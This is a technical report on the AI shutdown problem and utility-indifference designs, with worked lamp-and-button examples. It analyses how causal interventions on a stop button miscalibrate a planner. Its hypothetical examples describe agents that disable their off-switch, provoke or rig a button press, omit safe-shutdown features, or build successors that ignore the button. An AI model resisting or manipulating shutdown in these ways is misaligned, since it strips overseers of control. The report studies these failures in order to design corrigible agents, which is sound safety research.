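# Miscalibration in agents whose objectives use causal interventions

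## Why an agent would plan as if a button had no causes

An agent that plans ahead needs a model of what causes what, and it ordinarily scores a plan by what it expects to happen if it carries the plan out. Some safety researchers have proposed agents that score their plans in an altered model, where a sensitive variable, usually whether a stop button is pressed, has no causes. In that model, accidents don't prompt anyone to press the button, and nothing the agent does makes a press more or less likely, so the agent has no reason to tamper with it. But people press real stop buttons because something has gone wrong. An agent that plans as if this were not so will act on probabilities that are wrong, sometimes by a lot, even if its knowledge of the world is excellent.

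The agent's world model is its predictions of what will actually happen. Its planning model is the possibly altered model in which it scores its plans. In an ordinary agent the two are the same, and problems start when a designer deliberately makes them differ.

### Seeing a low flame and setting one

A causal model is a graph of variables with arrows from causes to effects, plus a rule for each variable that determines its value from its causes and some noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level depends on the knob and whether the gas is connected, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and whether there is meat on the grill.

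Suppose the knob was on high, and now the flame is low. A cook who walks back to the grill and sees the low flame can infer that somebody turned the knob down. This is conditioning, which means learning a variable's value and updating beliefs about its causes as well as its effects. Now suppose instead that somebody overrides the mechanism and forces the flame to low (the encyclopedia suggests kerosene and a match). The meat comes out rare in both cases, but this time the knob is still on high. This is an intervention, usually written do(flame = low).

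*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines do(X = x) as deleting the rule that normally produces X, putting the constant x in its place, and leaving every other rule alone. On the graph, this removes every arrow into X. The probability of Y given do(X = x) is the probability of Y in the modified model. Interventions work similarly in *probability trees*, which lay out the possible courses of events as branches. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (2020) explains that an intervention affects only what lies downstream of the event, whereas conditioning also carries information about what happened upstream.

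Observing a variable and forcing its value differ most sharply in what they imply about a second variable when the two variables share a cause and neither affects the other. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a very simple example. A hidden variable U equals 1 with probability p, and both X and Y copy it. An agent that observes X = 1 can conclude that U = 1 and therefore that Y = 1, but forcing X to 1 tells it nothing about U, so the probability that Y = 1 stays at p. If p is small, the two probabilities for Y = 1 differ by nearly 1.

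Interventional probabilities still give correct forecasts when somebody actually intervenes. Education and health insurance normally influence who takes a drug, but in a randomised trial a coin flip decides. The model without arrows from education and insurance to taking the drug is then the true model of the people in the trial.

Decision theorists apply the same device to choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on a fifth of days and cannot feel it. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. To her, a banana is worth 1 and a migraine is worth −20. If she conditions on her choice, the chance of a migraine is about 0.65 if she eats the banana and 0.12 if she abstains, so abstaining has the higher expected utility (about −2.4, against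 −12 for eating). But bananas do not cause migraines, so abstaining would be "managing the news", which means choosing an action because it would be good evidence and not for what it causes. If she treats her choice as an intervention, the chance of a migraine is 0.26 either way, and eating the banana has the higher expected utility (−4.2, against −5.2 for abstaining).

Severing the arrow is defensible here because Cheryl makes the choice herself. The encyclopedia notes that if she knows she is intervening, she should think of the arrow from deficiency to banana as really gone, and then conditioning and intervening agree. A stop button is different because it is set by an operator rather than the agent, and the operator's reasons for pressing it or not still affect the button while the agent plans.

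### Why a planner would go after its off-switch

The worry behind making an agent plan as if a button had no causes is at least as old as *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. He pointed out that the AI could still misbehave, but would first have to get control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named the general problem in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible system goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though rational agents have reasons by default to resist being shut down or having their preferences changed.

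The shutdown problem, as Thornley (2024) states it in *The shutdown problem*, is to design agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Any one of these is easy to get if the designer gives up on the others. They conflict because an agent can usually do more towards its goal while it is running, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no wish to survive. It can do so by ordinary means. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a chatbot that aims to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. The chatbot could shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or it could open a new chat window after the user does.

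Thornley's theorems make the conflict fairly precise. He considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, which lowers its probability, or try to cause one, which raises it. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably choose to prevent a press. Most of these conditions look like minimum requirements for sensible planning. One is just that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher chance of X.

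Thornley argues that a useful agent will have trouble staying neutral about whether it keeps running. For example, an agent might discover facts and prefer more facts to fewer, with anything from zero to five discovered in either a short run or a long one. This gives 36 pairs of a short run with a long run. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and don't change with the options available, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has something to gain from the button being pressed or from it staying unpressed. A further theorem shows that an agent that is even minimally patient will in some cases give up something now to manipulate the button later, and that the more patient it is, the more it will give up. These results don't establish that any particular machine will resist shutdown, but a designer who wants a guarantee that it won't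 has to break at least one of the theorems' conditions.

A control incentive is a reason, arising from the objective, for the agent to influence a variable as a means to its goal. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, supply a test for it. Imagine that the variable behaved as it would have under some other decision, while every other effect of the agent's actual decision stayed the same. If the expected payoff changes, and does so for every optimal policy, the agent has a control incentive over that variable. They also prove a shortcut for single decisions. A graph leaves room for such an incentive if and only if some chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the payoff. Deleting an arrow from that chain is therefore an obvious remedy, provided no other chain runs through the same variable. (The shortcut reveals nothing about how strong an incentive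 is.)

The same thing can happen with events other than button presses. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands to adults at the door and later sells drinks to people who wear them. Humans check one in a hundred of its decisions and penalise mistakes. The robot's expected reward is about 0.5 per guest if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody. It therefore has an incentive to give everybody a wristband, although the designers meant wristbands to restrict sales.

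### A fault, a lamp and an operator

A small example shows the difficulty. A machine develops a fault with probability 0.2. A fault lights a lamp, which otherwise stays off, and the agent sees the lamp before choosing an action. The operator then presses stop with probability 0.9 if there is a fault and 0.05 if there is none.

The agent can continue its work, which scores 10 if the operator does not stop it and −15 if the operator does. It can wind down, which scores 4 either way. It can also disable the button first, which subtracts 1 from its score. These scores come from the agent's objective, which leaves out any harm the operator is trying to prevent, so the agent and the operator can prefer different actions.

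An accurate planner uses the true probabilities, so with the lamp on it values continuing at 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 15 = −12.5. With the lamp off, it values continuing at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 15 = 8.75. Disabling the button and then continuing yields 10, minus a penalty of 1 for disabling it, for a total of 9 whether the lamp is on or off.

| Plan | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | −12.5 | 8.75 |
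| Wind down | 4 | 4 |
| Disable the button, then continue | 9 | 9 |

So the accurate planner disables the button every time and earns 9 points. It does this even when the lamp is off, where the chance of a press is one in twenty and disabling the button gains a quarter of a point. If it couldn't reach the button, it would wind down when the lamp was on and continue when the lamp was off, averaging 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 8.75 = 7.8 points.

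The test from Everitt and colleagues detects the incentive. It evaluates the plan of disabling the button and continuing, but has the button behave as it would have if the agent had left it alone. When the lamp is on, the payoff drops from 9 to −13.5. Better forecasting would not remove the incentive, because the planner's forecasts are already perfect. The planner disables the button because it correctly predicts what the operator is likely to do.

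### What an agent predicts and what it acts on

Probabilities are calibrated when events given probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies much the same standard to causal models. If a model gives probability 0.25 to an adult's highest degree being a bachelor's, a large random survey should find that this is true of about a quarter of adults, and a very different result is evidence against the model.

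Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If the agent leaves the button alone, the operator presses it in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22% of rounds. A forecaster who said "22%" every round would be calibrated, but useless in the rounds that matter, when the lamp is on and the true figure is 90%. This forecaster lacks resolution, which requires forecasts to differ between cases where the event's real frequency differs.

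For an agent there is another complication. Its forecasts and its behaviour can disagree. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare two agents facing a coin toss. One is convinced that the coin can only land tails, so it will bet on tails at any odds. The other has no such illusion, but its designers have fixed its reward at a constant c whenever the coin lands heads. If heads has probability q, any policy is worth

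q × c + (1 − q) × (what the policy earns given tails).

The policy affects only the last term, so the undeceived agent picks whatever does best given tails, and it too will bet on tails at any odds. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove the equivalence for any "unriggable" event, meaning one whose probability the agent cannot change by its choice of policy. If the agent could change that probability, it might prefer to do so. The odd reward is attractive to a designer because an agent with a false belief about coins would have to explain away the first heads it saw, while the agent with the odd reward already knew heads was possible.

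The effective probability of an event is the probability an agent acts on, as shown by its choices and bets, whatever its world model contains. In the lamp example, a single choice bounds it. If we ignore the option of disabling the button, continuing at a press probability of p is worth 10 − 25p, which beats winding down only if p is below 0.24. An agent that sees the lamp, leaves the button alone and continues anyway therefore has an effective probability below 0.24 for an event that happens nine times in ten. Its world model may still contain the right number, so an overseer who asked for a forecast would hear "0.9" and could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

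### One deletion, two arrows

The agent tries to influence the button because its planning model has an arrow from its action to the button and another from the button to its payoff. Removing the first arrow removes the incentive. In Thornley's terms, leaving, preventing and causing would then all give the same probability of a press, so the agent would have no reason to prevent or cause one. It would still treat the lamp as evidence that a press was coming. It would wind down when the lamp was on, continue when it was off, and earn 7.8, as a designer would hope.

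An intervention on the button does more than that. The button has two causes in this model, the fault and the agent's action, and a single rule combines them. The full probability of a round is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(fault) × P(lamp | fault) × P(action | lamp) × P(button | fault, action).

Applying do(button = pressed) or do(button = unpressed) replaces the whole last factor with a fixed value for the button. Because that factor contains the button's dependence on both action and fault, the replacement deletes both arrows. It deletes the arrow from action to button, as the designer wanted (the "intended cut"), but also the arrow from fault to button (the "collateral cut").

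When the lamp lights in the world, a later button press is more likely. After the collateral cut, the lamp is evidence only of a fault in the planning model, so the link between lamp and press has become a severed correlation. The link is real, and the agent's world model may represent it well, but it is absent from the model the agent uses to score its plans.

With its rule gone, the button has no probability in the planning model, so the designer must supply a weight w for the pressed case, as in the causal indifference proposal that Carey and Everitt review. Continuing then scores 10 − 25w and disabling the button first scores 9 − 25w, so the agent never disables it at any w, as intended. But w is the same whether the lamp is on or off. If w is 0.22, the true overall rate of presses, continuing scores 4.5 against 4 for winding down, so the agent continues even when the lamp is lit and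 continuing is really worth −12.5. If w is above 0.24, the agent winds down every time, including the four rounds in five when nothing is wrong and continuing is worth 8.75. No fixed weight gets both cases right, because the deleted arrow held the information about how likely a press is in each case.

Conditioning on the button would keep that arrow, but it would also keep the arrow from action to button, which gives the agent a reason to manage the news. Mathematically, the second arrow can be cut without cutting the first. Everitt and colleagues also define a soft intervention, which replaces a variable's rule with another that may still depend on its causes. In the lamp example, the new rule would have the operator respond to faults regardless of the agent's action. This rule is trivial to write because the example has one fault, one lamp and one operator, all of them on the graph. A real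 operator presses for reasons that no designer has listed, and some of those reasons will be things the agent did. The intended cut, between action and button, is usually easy to make. The rest of this report focuses on the collateral cut, which is what each design does to the button's other causes.

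## How to find what was severed and measure the error

The collateral cut in the lamp example is easy to spot because the example has so few variables. For a larger system, a designer needs a procedure:

1. Draw the real graph, including the agent's action and its payoff.
2. Mark the variable that the planning model sets by intervention.
3. List every cause of that variable, then cross out the agent's own action, because the designer meant to cut that arrow.
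4. For each remaining cause, ask whether the agent observes it, directly or through some sign of it. Also ask whether it affects the payoff by a route that avoids the marked variable.

If the agent observes a cause of the button, the cut stops it from using that observation to predict a press. This error is "lost prediction". If a cause of the button also affects the payoff directly, the cut stops the agent from using a press to infer that cause. This error is "lost diagnosis". In the lamp example, the only remaining cause is the fault. The agent observes the fault through the lamp, but the payoff depends only on the action and the button, so the error should come from lost prediction, not lost diagnosis.

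With a real operator, the list will be incomplete, so it is safest to add a node for everything else the operator knows and to assume that this node affects the payoff until there is evidence that it doesn't.

### When the cut is harmless

Suppose the agent has made observations o and is considering action a. If the designer had made only the intended cut, the expected payoff would be

Σ P(b | o) × E[payoff | do(a), b, o],

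where the sum runs over the two states b of the button, and P(b | o) is the probability of each state if the agent leaves the button alone. A planner that intervenes on the button calculates this instead:

Σ w(b) × E[payoff | do(a), do(b), o].

The results are sure to agree if setting the button leads to the same expected payoff as learning its state, and the weights w match the button's real probabilities given what the agent has seen.

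The do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting probabilities that contain interventions, provides a test for the expected payoffs. Pearl's version of the second rule allows do(b) to replace b if the payoff is independent of the button, given the action and the observations, in a graph without the arrows into the action or out of the button. Without its outgoing arrows, the button can be connected to the payoff only through its own causes. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, state the condition more simply as the requirement that no back-door path run from the button to the payoff, given the action and the observations.

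A path here is any chain of linked variables, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path is an open path that starts with an arrow into the button. If the agent knows a variable in the middle of a causal chain, or knows a common cause, the path through that variable is closed. But a path through a common effect stays closed until the agent learns the effect or something downstream of it.

The lamp example passes this part of the test. One path runs from the button back to the fault, then through the lamp and the action to the payoff, but do(a) removes the arrow from the lamp to the action. Another path runs from the button back to the action and then to the payoff, and fixing the action blocks it.

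A new observation can make a harmless cut harmful. Suppose that faults and power surges each occur in a fifth of rounds, independently, and that an alarm sounds if either occurs. The operator presses the button only for surges, and faults lower the payoff. If the agent can't hear the alarm, a press carries no information about faults, and the cut passes the test. If the agent hears the alarm, the probability of a fault rises to 0.2/0.36, or about 0.56. A press would then bring it back down to 0.2, because the surge already accounts for the alarm. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), a survey of research on causal beliefs, calls this "explaining away". Under do(pressed), however, the probability stays at 0.56. So a designer has to test with the agent's actual observations, and test again whenever somebody adds a sensor.

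The test can also fail a cut that does no damage, because it uses only the arrows and not the numbers. If faults lowered the payoff in the lamp example, the path from the button through the fault to the payoff would be open. But the lamp indicates faults perfectly, so an agent that had seen the lamp would learn nothing more about faults from a button press.

The weights fail in the lamp example because no fixed w is right both with the lamp on and with it off. Everitt and colleagues describe a graphical check that can catch this without any numbers. An observation is "requisite" if it is still connected to the payoff once the agent knows its action and its other observations. In the real graph the lamp is requisite because it is connected to the payoff through the fault and the button. After do(b), nothing connects it to the payoff. A designer can compare the requisite observations before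 and after the cut to find those the planner no longer has a reason to use.

Everitt and colleagues also call an observation material if losing it lowers the agent's best attainable payoff. For an accurate planner that can't reach the button, the lamp adds 3.3 points a round, raising the average from 4.5 to 7.8, but in the planning model it adds nothing.

### Lost prediction and lost diagnosis

Suppose that the designer sets w to the true overall rate of presses, 0.22, and that the agent leaves the button alone. A fault and a press occur together in 18% of rounds, and a press occurs without a fault in 4%. After a press, then, the probability of a fault is 0.18/0.22, or about 0.82. Four probabilities differ between the world and the planning model:

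| Probability | In the world | In the planning model |
|---|---|---|
| Press, given a fault | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Press, given no fault | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Fault, given a press | 0.82 | 0.2 |
| Fault, given no press | 0.026 | 0.2 |

The top two rows are cases of lost prediction, and the bottom two are cases of lost diagnosis. In the original example, only lost prediction affects the agent's expected payoff.

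Lost diagnosis matters in a variant with no lamp, where a fault spoils the machine's output. A run that the operator doesn't stop now earns 10 if the machine is sound and 0 if it is faulty. A stopped run still scores −15, and winding down still scores 4. The agent observes nothing, so 0.22 is exactly the right weight and no prediction is lost. But an open back-door path runs from the button through the fault to the payoff.

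In reality, the operator catches nine in ten faults. Only 2% of rounds go unstopped and produce spoiled output, while 76% go unstopped and produce good output. Continuing is therefore worth 0.76 × 10 − 0.22 × 15 = 4.3, so an accurate planner that couldn't reach the button would continue.

The planning model treats presses and faults as independent, so it predicts good output in only 0.78 × 0.8 = 62.4% of rounds. Continuing then appears to be worth 6.24 − 3.3 = 2.94, and the planner winds down. It has the right probabilities for a press and for a fault, but it does not account for the operator stopping runs that would have failed anyway.

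The gap of 1.36 points is 10 times the covariance between "the operator doesn't stop the run" and "the machine is sound", which is 0.136. The covariance matters because good output requires both conditions. If a fault subtracted 5 points whether or not the button was pressed, the expected payoff of continuing would be 7.8 − 3.3 − 1 = 3.5 in both models. The planner's beliefs about faults after a press would be just as wrong, but its expected payoff would be right, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are correlated. So for a single choice, losing the diagnosis changes the expected payoff only if the payoff depends on the combination of the cause and the button. An agent that can act again after the press can also use the diagnosis to choose that action.

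### Calibrated, but with no resolution

Proper scoring rules can measure how much a constant forecast of 0.22 loses by lacking resolution. They penalize forecasts in a way that makes reporting the real probability the forecaster's best strategy. One of the simplest is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a press as 1 and no press as 0.

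*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) splits the expected score into the uncertainty of the event, minus the forecast's resolution, plus a penalty for miscalibration. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive a version that suits a severed correlation better. They divide the loss into miscalibration, the information lost between what the forecaster could see and what the forecast reflects, and the uncertainty that would remain even if the forecaster used everything it saw. In the lamp example this gives:

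| Forecast of a press | Brier score | Miscalibration | Information lost | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 with the lamp on, 0.05 with it off | 0.056 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Always 0.22 | 0.172 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Always 0 | 0.220 | 0.048 | 0.116 | 0.056 |

The information lost is the average squared distance between 0.22 and the correct forecast: 0.2 × 0.68² + 0.8 × 0.17² = 0.116. A forecast of 0 loses the same information and is also miscalibrated by 0.22² = 0.048. An agent can act on a forecast of 0 without believing it, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's undeceived agent does when it bets on tails.

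Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also show that adjusting a forecast after the fact can reduce miscalibration but can't restore lost information, because the adjusted forecast still depends only on the original one. A designer who moves w from 0 to 0.22 therefore recovers 0.048 of the loss, but no choice of w recovers the other 0.116. A standard calibration audit wouldn't reveal this remaining loss. It groups rounds by forecast and compares each group's forecast with the frequency of the event. A planner with a fixed weight of 0.22 has only one group, and 22% of its rounds end in a press, as predicted.

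To find the lost information, an auditor has to group rounds by what the agent saw. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a high-capacity model as a stand-in for the best possible forecast. For an agent that has both a world model and a planning model, the world model is an obvious candidate. Comparing its forecasts with the planning weights isolates the error that the cut introduces. Comparing the weights with actual presses, in rounds where the agent left the button alone, gives the total error, including any mistakes in the world model. (Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true world model, so in their setting the two comparisons would agree.)

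### The error in bits

The logarithmic score charges a forecaster −log₂ of the probability it gave to whatever happened. It is useful here because the loss from the cut then has a simple formula. Write f for the state of the machine, which the lamp reveals. The expected extra loss from using w(b) in place of the correct probability P(b | f) is

Σ P(f, b) × log₂ [P(b | f) / w(b)].

Multiplying and dividing by P(b) inside the logarithm splits this into two sums:

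Σ P(f, b) × log₂ [P(b | f) / P(b)] + Σ P(b) × log₂ [P(b) / w(b)].

The left-hand sum is the mutual information between fault and button, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The cut adds this much error whatever weight the designer chooses. The right-hand sum is the divergence of the weights from the true rate, and it is zero only if w is the true rate.

In the lamp example, uncertainty about a press is 0.76 bits when the lamp's state is unknown and 0.32 bits when it is known, so the mutual information is 0.44 bits. If the weight w is 0.22, the total loss is also 0.44 bits. A designer who chose w = 0.5 because it seemed neutral would add 0.24 bits to the loss. A weight of 0 makes the loss infinite, because presses do happen.

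Mutual information is symmetric, so the same 0.44 bits measures how much an agent could learn about a fault from a press. What the agent can see determines how much of this loss is in prediction and how much is in diagnosis. With a perfect lamp the loss is all in prediction, and with no lamp it is all in diagnosis. Suppose the lamp lights in 90% of rounds with a fault and 10% of rounds without one. The lamp then shares 0.24 bits with the button, which is the lost prediction. The remaining 0.20 bits is the lost diagnosis, which is what the agent could still learn about the fault from a press after seeing the lamp. Better instruments therefore shift the loss from diagnosis to prediction without reducing the total.

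Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, developed a closely related measure for a different purpose. They wanted an objective way to tell weak arrows from strong ones, so that a modeller could decide how much detail a graph needs. They define an arrow's strength as the relative entropy between the joint distributions before and after cutting it. For a graph with only one cause and one effect, this equals their mutual information.

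If the button has several causes, the designer should calculate the mutual information between the button and all of them together (leaving out the agent's action) instead of adding up separate figures, because an intervention on the button deletes all of its incoming arrows at once. Separate figures can miss dependence that appears only when the causes are taken together. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a variable that equals 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coin flips equals 1. Changing one coin has no effect on the variable's overall statistics, although the two coins together determine it. Similarly, suppose two sensors trip independently, each with probability 1/2, and an operator presses stop whenever exactly one of them trips. Each sensor then shares 0 bits with the button, while the pair shares 1 bit.

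The average can also hide the cases that matter most. In the lamp example, the loss is 1.53 bits when the lamp is on and 0.16 when it is off. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 rounds, and an operator presses in 90% of those rounds and 0.1% of the others, the mutual information is less than a thousandth of a bit. But when the fault occurs, a planner that uses the overall rate puts the probability of a press at about 0.001 instead of 0.9. A designer should therefore check the loss for each observation as well as the average. The designer should also check the payoffs, because bits measure the quality of a forecast, not the points or bets lost by relying on a bad one.

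### People who fit the wrong graph to good data

Economists have studied a similar error in people. Ran Spiegler's *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* models an agent with accurate long-run data and a mistaken causal graph. The agent finds how often each variable takes each value given its supposed causes, multiplies these frequencies together according to the graph, and uses the result to forecast one variable after observing another.

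According to Spiegler, such forecasts are right on average for any data only if the graph is "perfect", meaning that whenever two variables both cause a third, an arrow links them directly. A graph with no arrows is perfect. An agent that used it would miss every correlation and never change a forecast, but its average forecast of each variable would be correct. Likewise, the planner that always uses 0.22 is right about the button on average but misses the button's correlations with other variables.

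The planner's forecasts of the payoff are less reliable. In the variant with spoiled output, the fault and the button both affect the payoff, but after the cut no arrow links them. This makes the planning graph imperfect, and the planner values continuing at 2.94 when it is worth 4.3. By Spiegler's theorem, this kind of error arises when an agent ignores a correlation between two things it regards as causes of a third.

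Someone else can exploit the neglect. In one of Spiegler's examples, a product is good or bad with equal probability, and its review score is 1 point if it is good plus 1 point if the firm sponsors the review. Consumers know that sponsorship raises scores, but they think firms sponsor good and bad products equally often. If sponsorship costs nothing, the firm does best by sponsoring half the reviews of bad products and none of the reviews of good ones. A score of 1 then comes from a good product two times in three, but consumers put the probability at three in four. Their average estimate of the probability of a good product rises from 0.5 to 0.5625.

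That is the most the firm can gain in this example, and Spiegler finds many cases in which systematic fooling is impossible. For instance, if the variables are jointly normal, even an imperfect graph gives forecasts that are correct on average, because all the relationships are linear and the errors cancel. But a perfect graph can still produce biased forecasts if the agent observes several connected variables that its graph doesn't link directly to one another, as a machine with many instruments often does.

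Being right on average is also a weak standard for an agent that has to act. As Ambuehl and colleagues explain, a wrong causal graph can be good enough for prediction if it implies the same conditional independences as the true one. An agent needs the true graph to predict the effects of every possible intervention, but some mistakes are harmless if it can act on only one variable and cares about only a few others.

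An imposed intervention differs from Spiegler's setting in ways that mostly make the problem worse. His agents take their frequencies from data, so an agent that wrongly thought the button had no causes would still use the true overall rate. In a planning model, the designer chooses w, which can be far from that rate. His agents also believe their graphs, so asking them for a forecast would reveal the mistake. Asking a planner with an accurate world model would not reveal it, because the planner's forecast would be accurate.

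Spiegler's agents also keep refitting their models as their own behaviour changes the data. Ambuehl and colleagues describe his "Dieter's Dilemma", in which a person takes a supplement that hides a symptom, wrongly thinking the symptom causes the disease. When she rarely takes it, the symptom and the disease go together, so the supplement looks effective and she takes it more often. When she always takes it, the link disappears from her data and she takes it less often. She therefore settles somewhere in between. A fixed w doesn't respond to evidence. If the agent became more careful and the operator pressed half as often, Spiegler's agent would lower its estimate to 0.11, while the planner would keep using 0.22 until somebody changed it.

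## Designs that set the event by fiat

A designer can cut the link between a button and its causes without changing the agent's beliefs. The earliest proposals changed only the agent's reward, and the agent then behaved as if nobody would ever press the button. Later proposals intervene on the button explicitly. They fix some faults in the reward-based designs, but each still has to replace the probability of a press with a number that doesn't depend on warning signs.

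### Making both outcomes worth the same

In Armstrong's detonator scenario, the AI wants to control the detonator because it expects less utility if the explosives go off. His remedy is to make the two outcomes equally valuable to it. The designer picks a random event X and arranges that X = 1 almost certainly sets off the explosives, while X = 0 leaves them alone. Let u be the AI's original utility function. For each history up to X, let U₁ be the average of u over the worlds where X = 1, and U₀ the average over the worlds where X = 0. The new utility function is

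v = u if X = 0, and v = u − U₁ + U₀ if X = 1.

If the AI expects a utility of 100 when the explosives don't go off and 5 when they do, the correction adds 95 to every world in which they go off. Both cases then average 100, and the AI gains nothing by changing the odds.

Armstrong proves that before X happens, the AI makes the same decisions whatever the probability that X = 1. One can easily predict those decisions by setting the probability to zero and asking what an AI with the original u would do. So the AI plans as if the explosives will never go off, although its world model may contain the correct probability.

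He had fairly modest hopes for the method. An AI that decided to defect would probably not seize the detonator first, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail. The designer wouldn't have to understand u, which might be too complicated for anyone to follow.

Armstrong wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement, so that its probability would stay constant and the AI could never discover in advance that X = 0 was impossible. That discovery would make the correction divide zero by zero. A quantum measurement also has no warning signs, so an AI that treats one outcome as impossible is badly wrong about the odds but ignores no evidence. Later designs applied the same kind of correction to an operator's decision to press a button, which does have warning signs.

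### Why a constant reward works like disbelief

Armstrong and O'Rourke say an agent has "effective disbelief" in an event Z when it behaves as if Z could never happen. The coin-toss agent that bets on tails is an example, and their Theorem 13 extends the result to any unriggable Z for which the agent always receives the same reward c.

To see why it works, let μ(h | π) be the probability of a complete history h if the agent follows policy π from now on. Let R(h) be the reward for that history and z(h) the probability that Z happened in it, which is usually 0 or 1.

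An agent that disbelieves in Z strikes out the histories where Z happens and rescales the rest so that their probabilities sum to 1. It values a policy at

D(π) = Σ R(h) (1 − z(h)) μ(h | π) / Σ (1 − z(h)) μ(h | π).

The denominator is the probability that Z doesn't happen, 1 − q. This is the same for every policy because Z is unriggable.

The other agent has accurate beliefs but receives c whenever Z happens. It values the same policy at

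Σ c z(h) μ(h | π) + Σ R(h) (1 − z(h)) μ(h | π) = qc + (1 − q) D(π).

Neither q nor c depends on the policy, so the two agents rank all policies identically as long as Z isn't certain.

If the agent bets against Z, it loses only in histories where its reward is c whether or not it bets. It will therefore accept any odds, as it did with the coin, so its effective probability for Z is zero.

A designer can make use of this. The concert robot hands out too many wristbands because humans check only one guest in a hundred. Armstrong and O'Rourke let Z be "the humans don't check this guest" and set the reward to zero whenever Z occurs. The checks are random, so the robot can't influence them, and it now plans as if humans will check every guest.

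The robot's guess about a guest's age is right two times in three. If a check is certain, giving a wristband to someone who looks old enough earns 1 point from a sale with probability 2/3 and a penalty of 1 with probability 1/3, for an average of 1/3. For someone who looks too young, the average is −1/3. Withholding the wristband averages 0 in both cases, because the humans correct any mistake and the later sale cancels the penalty. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to people it thinks are adults. The designers want it to act as if the probability of a check were 1, even though checks happen 1% of the time.

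### When the agent can change the odds

A stop button is usually riggable, in which case a constant reward for being stopped can make things worse. In the lamp example, suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of c whenever the operator stops the machine. With the lamp on, continuing is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9c, while disabling the button and continuing is worth 9. If c is 0, continuing is worth only 1, so the agent disables the button. If c is 20, continuing is worth 19, and the agent would do better still by making sure somebody stops it.

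Soares and colleagues prove that both failures are general. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will accept a loss to prevent a press. If it is too high, the agent will accept a loss to cause one, and an agent that can't reach the button might do something harmful to provoke the operators into pressing it. In their simplest setting, the right constant is the most the agent could earn with the button unpressed, which is 10 in the lamp example. But a constant goes out of date if, for example, an agent that starts out indifferent wins a lottery and then has much more to lose from being shut down.

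So they let the correction depend on what the agent does. In their model, the agent takes an action a, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. It has a normal utility function N for unpressed cases and a shutdown utility function S for pressed ones. After a press it receives S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[N | unpressed; a] − E[S | pressed; a].

The positive term compensates the agent for what it would have expected without a press, so it has nothing to gain by preventing one. The negative term takes away what it expects from S, so it has nothing to gain by causing one. Substituting f into the pressed case gives

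E[S | pressed; a] + f(a) = E[N | unpressed; a].

The pressed and unpressed cases now have the same expected value, so the probability of a press no longer affects the calculation. Before it sees the button, the agent maximises E[N | unpressed; a]. Afterwards, f(a) is a constant, so if the button was pressed, the agent maximises expected S.

In the lamp example, f is 25 for continuing, the difference between 10 and −15. With the lamp on, continuing scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−15 + 25) = 10, against 9 for disabling the button first and 4 for winding down. The agent leaves the button alone, as intended, but it acts as if the probability of a press were zero, so it continues even when the lamp is on. On the original scores, it averages 4.5 points a round instead of 7.8.

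An agent that plans as if it will never have to stop has no reason to prepare for stopping. Soares and colleagues imagine one that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt safely on a shutdown command, but it won't if doing so lowers N even slightly. Leaving the feature out greatly lowers the expected value of S after a press, but f subtracts that expected value, so the loss cancels. Leaving it out also slightly raises E[N | unpressed; a], and the agent gets that gain whether or not the button is pressed. For the same reason, it is willing to build successors that ignore the button.

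Armstrong and O'Rourke use corrections of this kind to move an agent smoothly from one reward to another, and they point out a related weakness. An agent that deleted the correction would neither gain nor lose expected reward, so the objective gives it no reason to keep the correction. They suggest making the correction slightly imperfect, so that the agent has a small reason to keep it.

### Bad news that the agent can delete

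Theorem 13 requires the event to have the same probability under every policy. Soares and colleagues' agent conditions on an event that it can influence, so its actions help determine which cases are left out of the average.

They show what goes wrong with a coin toss. Heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth 0. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so

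E[N | unpressed; arm] = 10.

The agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, but the agent's calculation no longer includes those bad outcomes. The agent is managing the news using the button it was supposed to be indifferent to.

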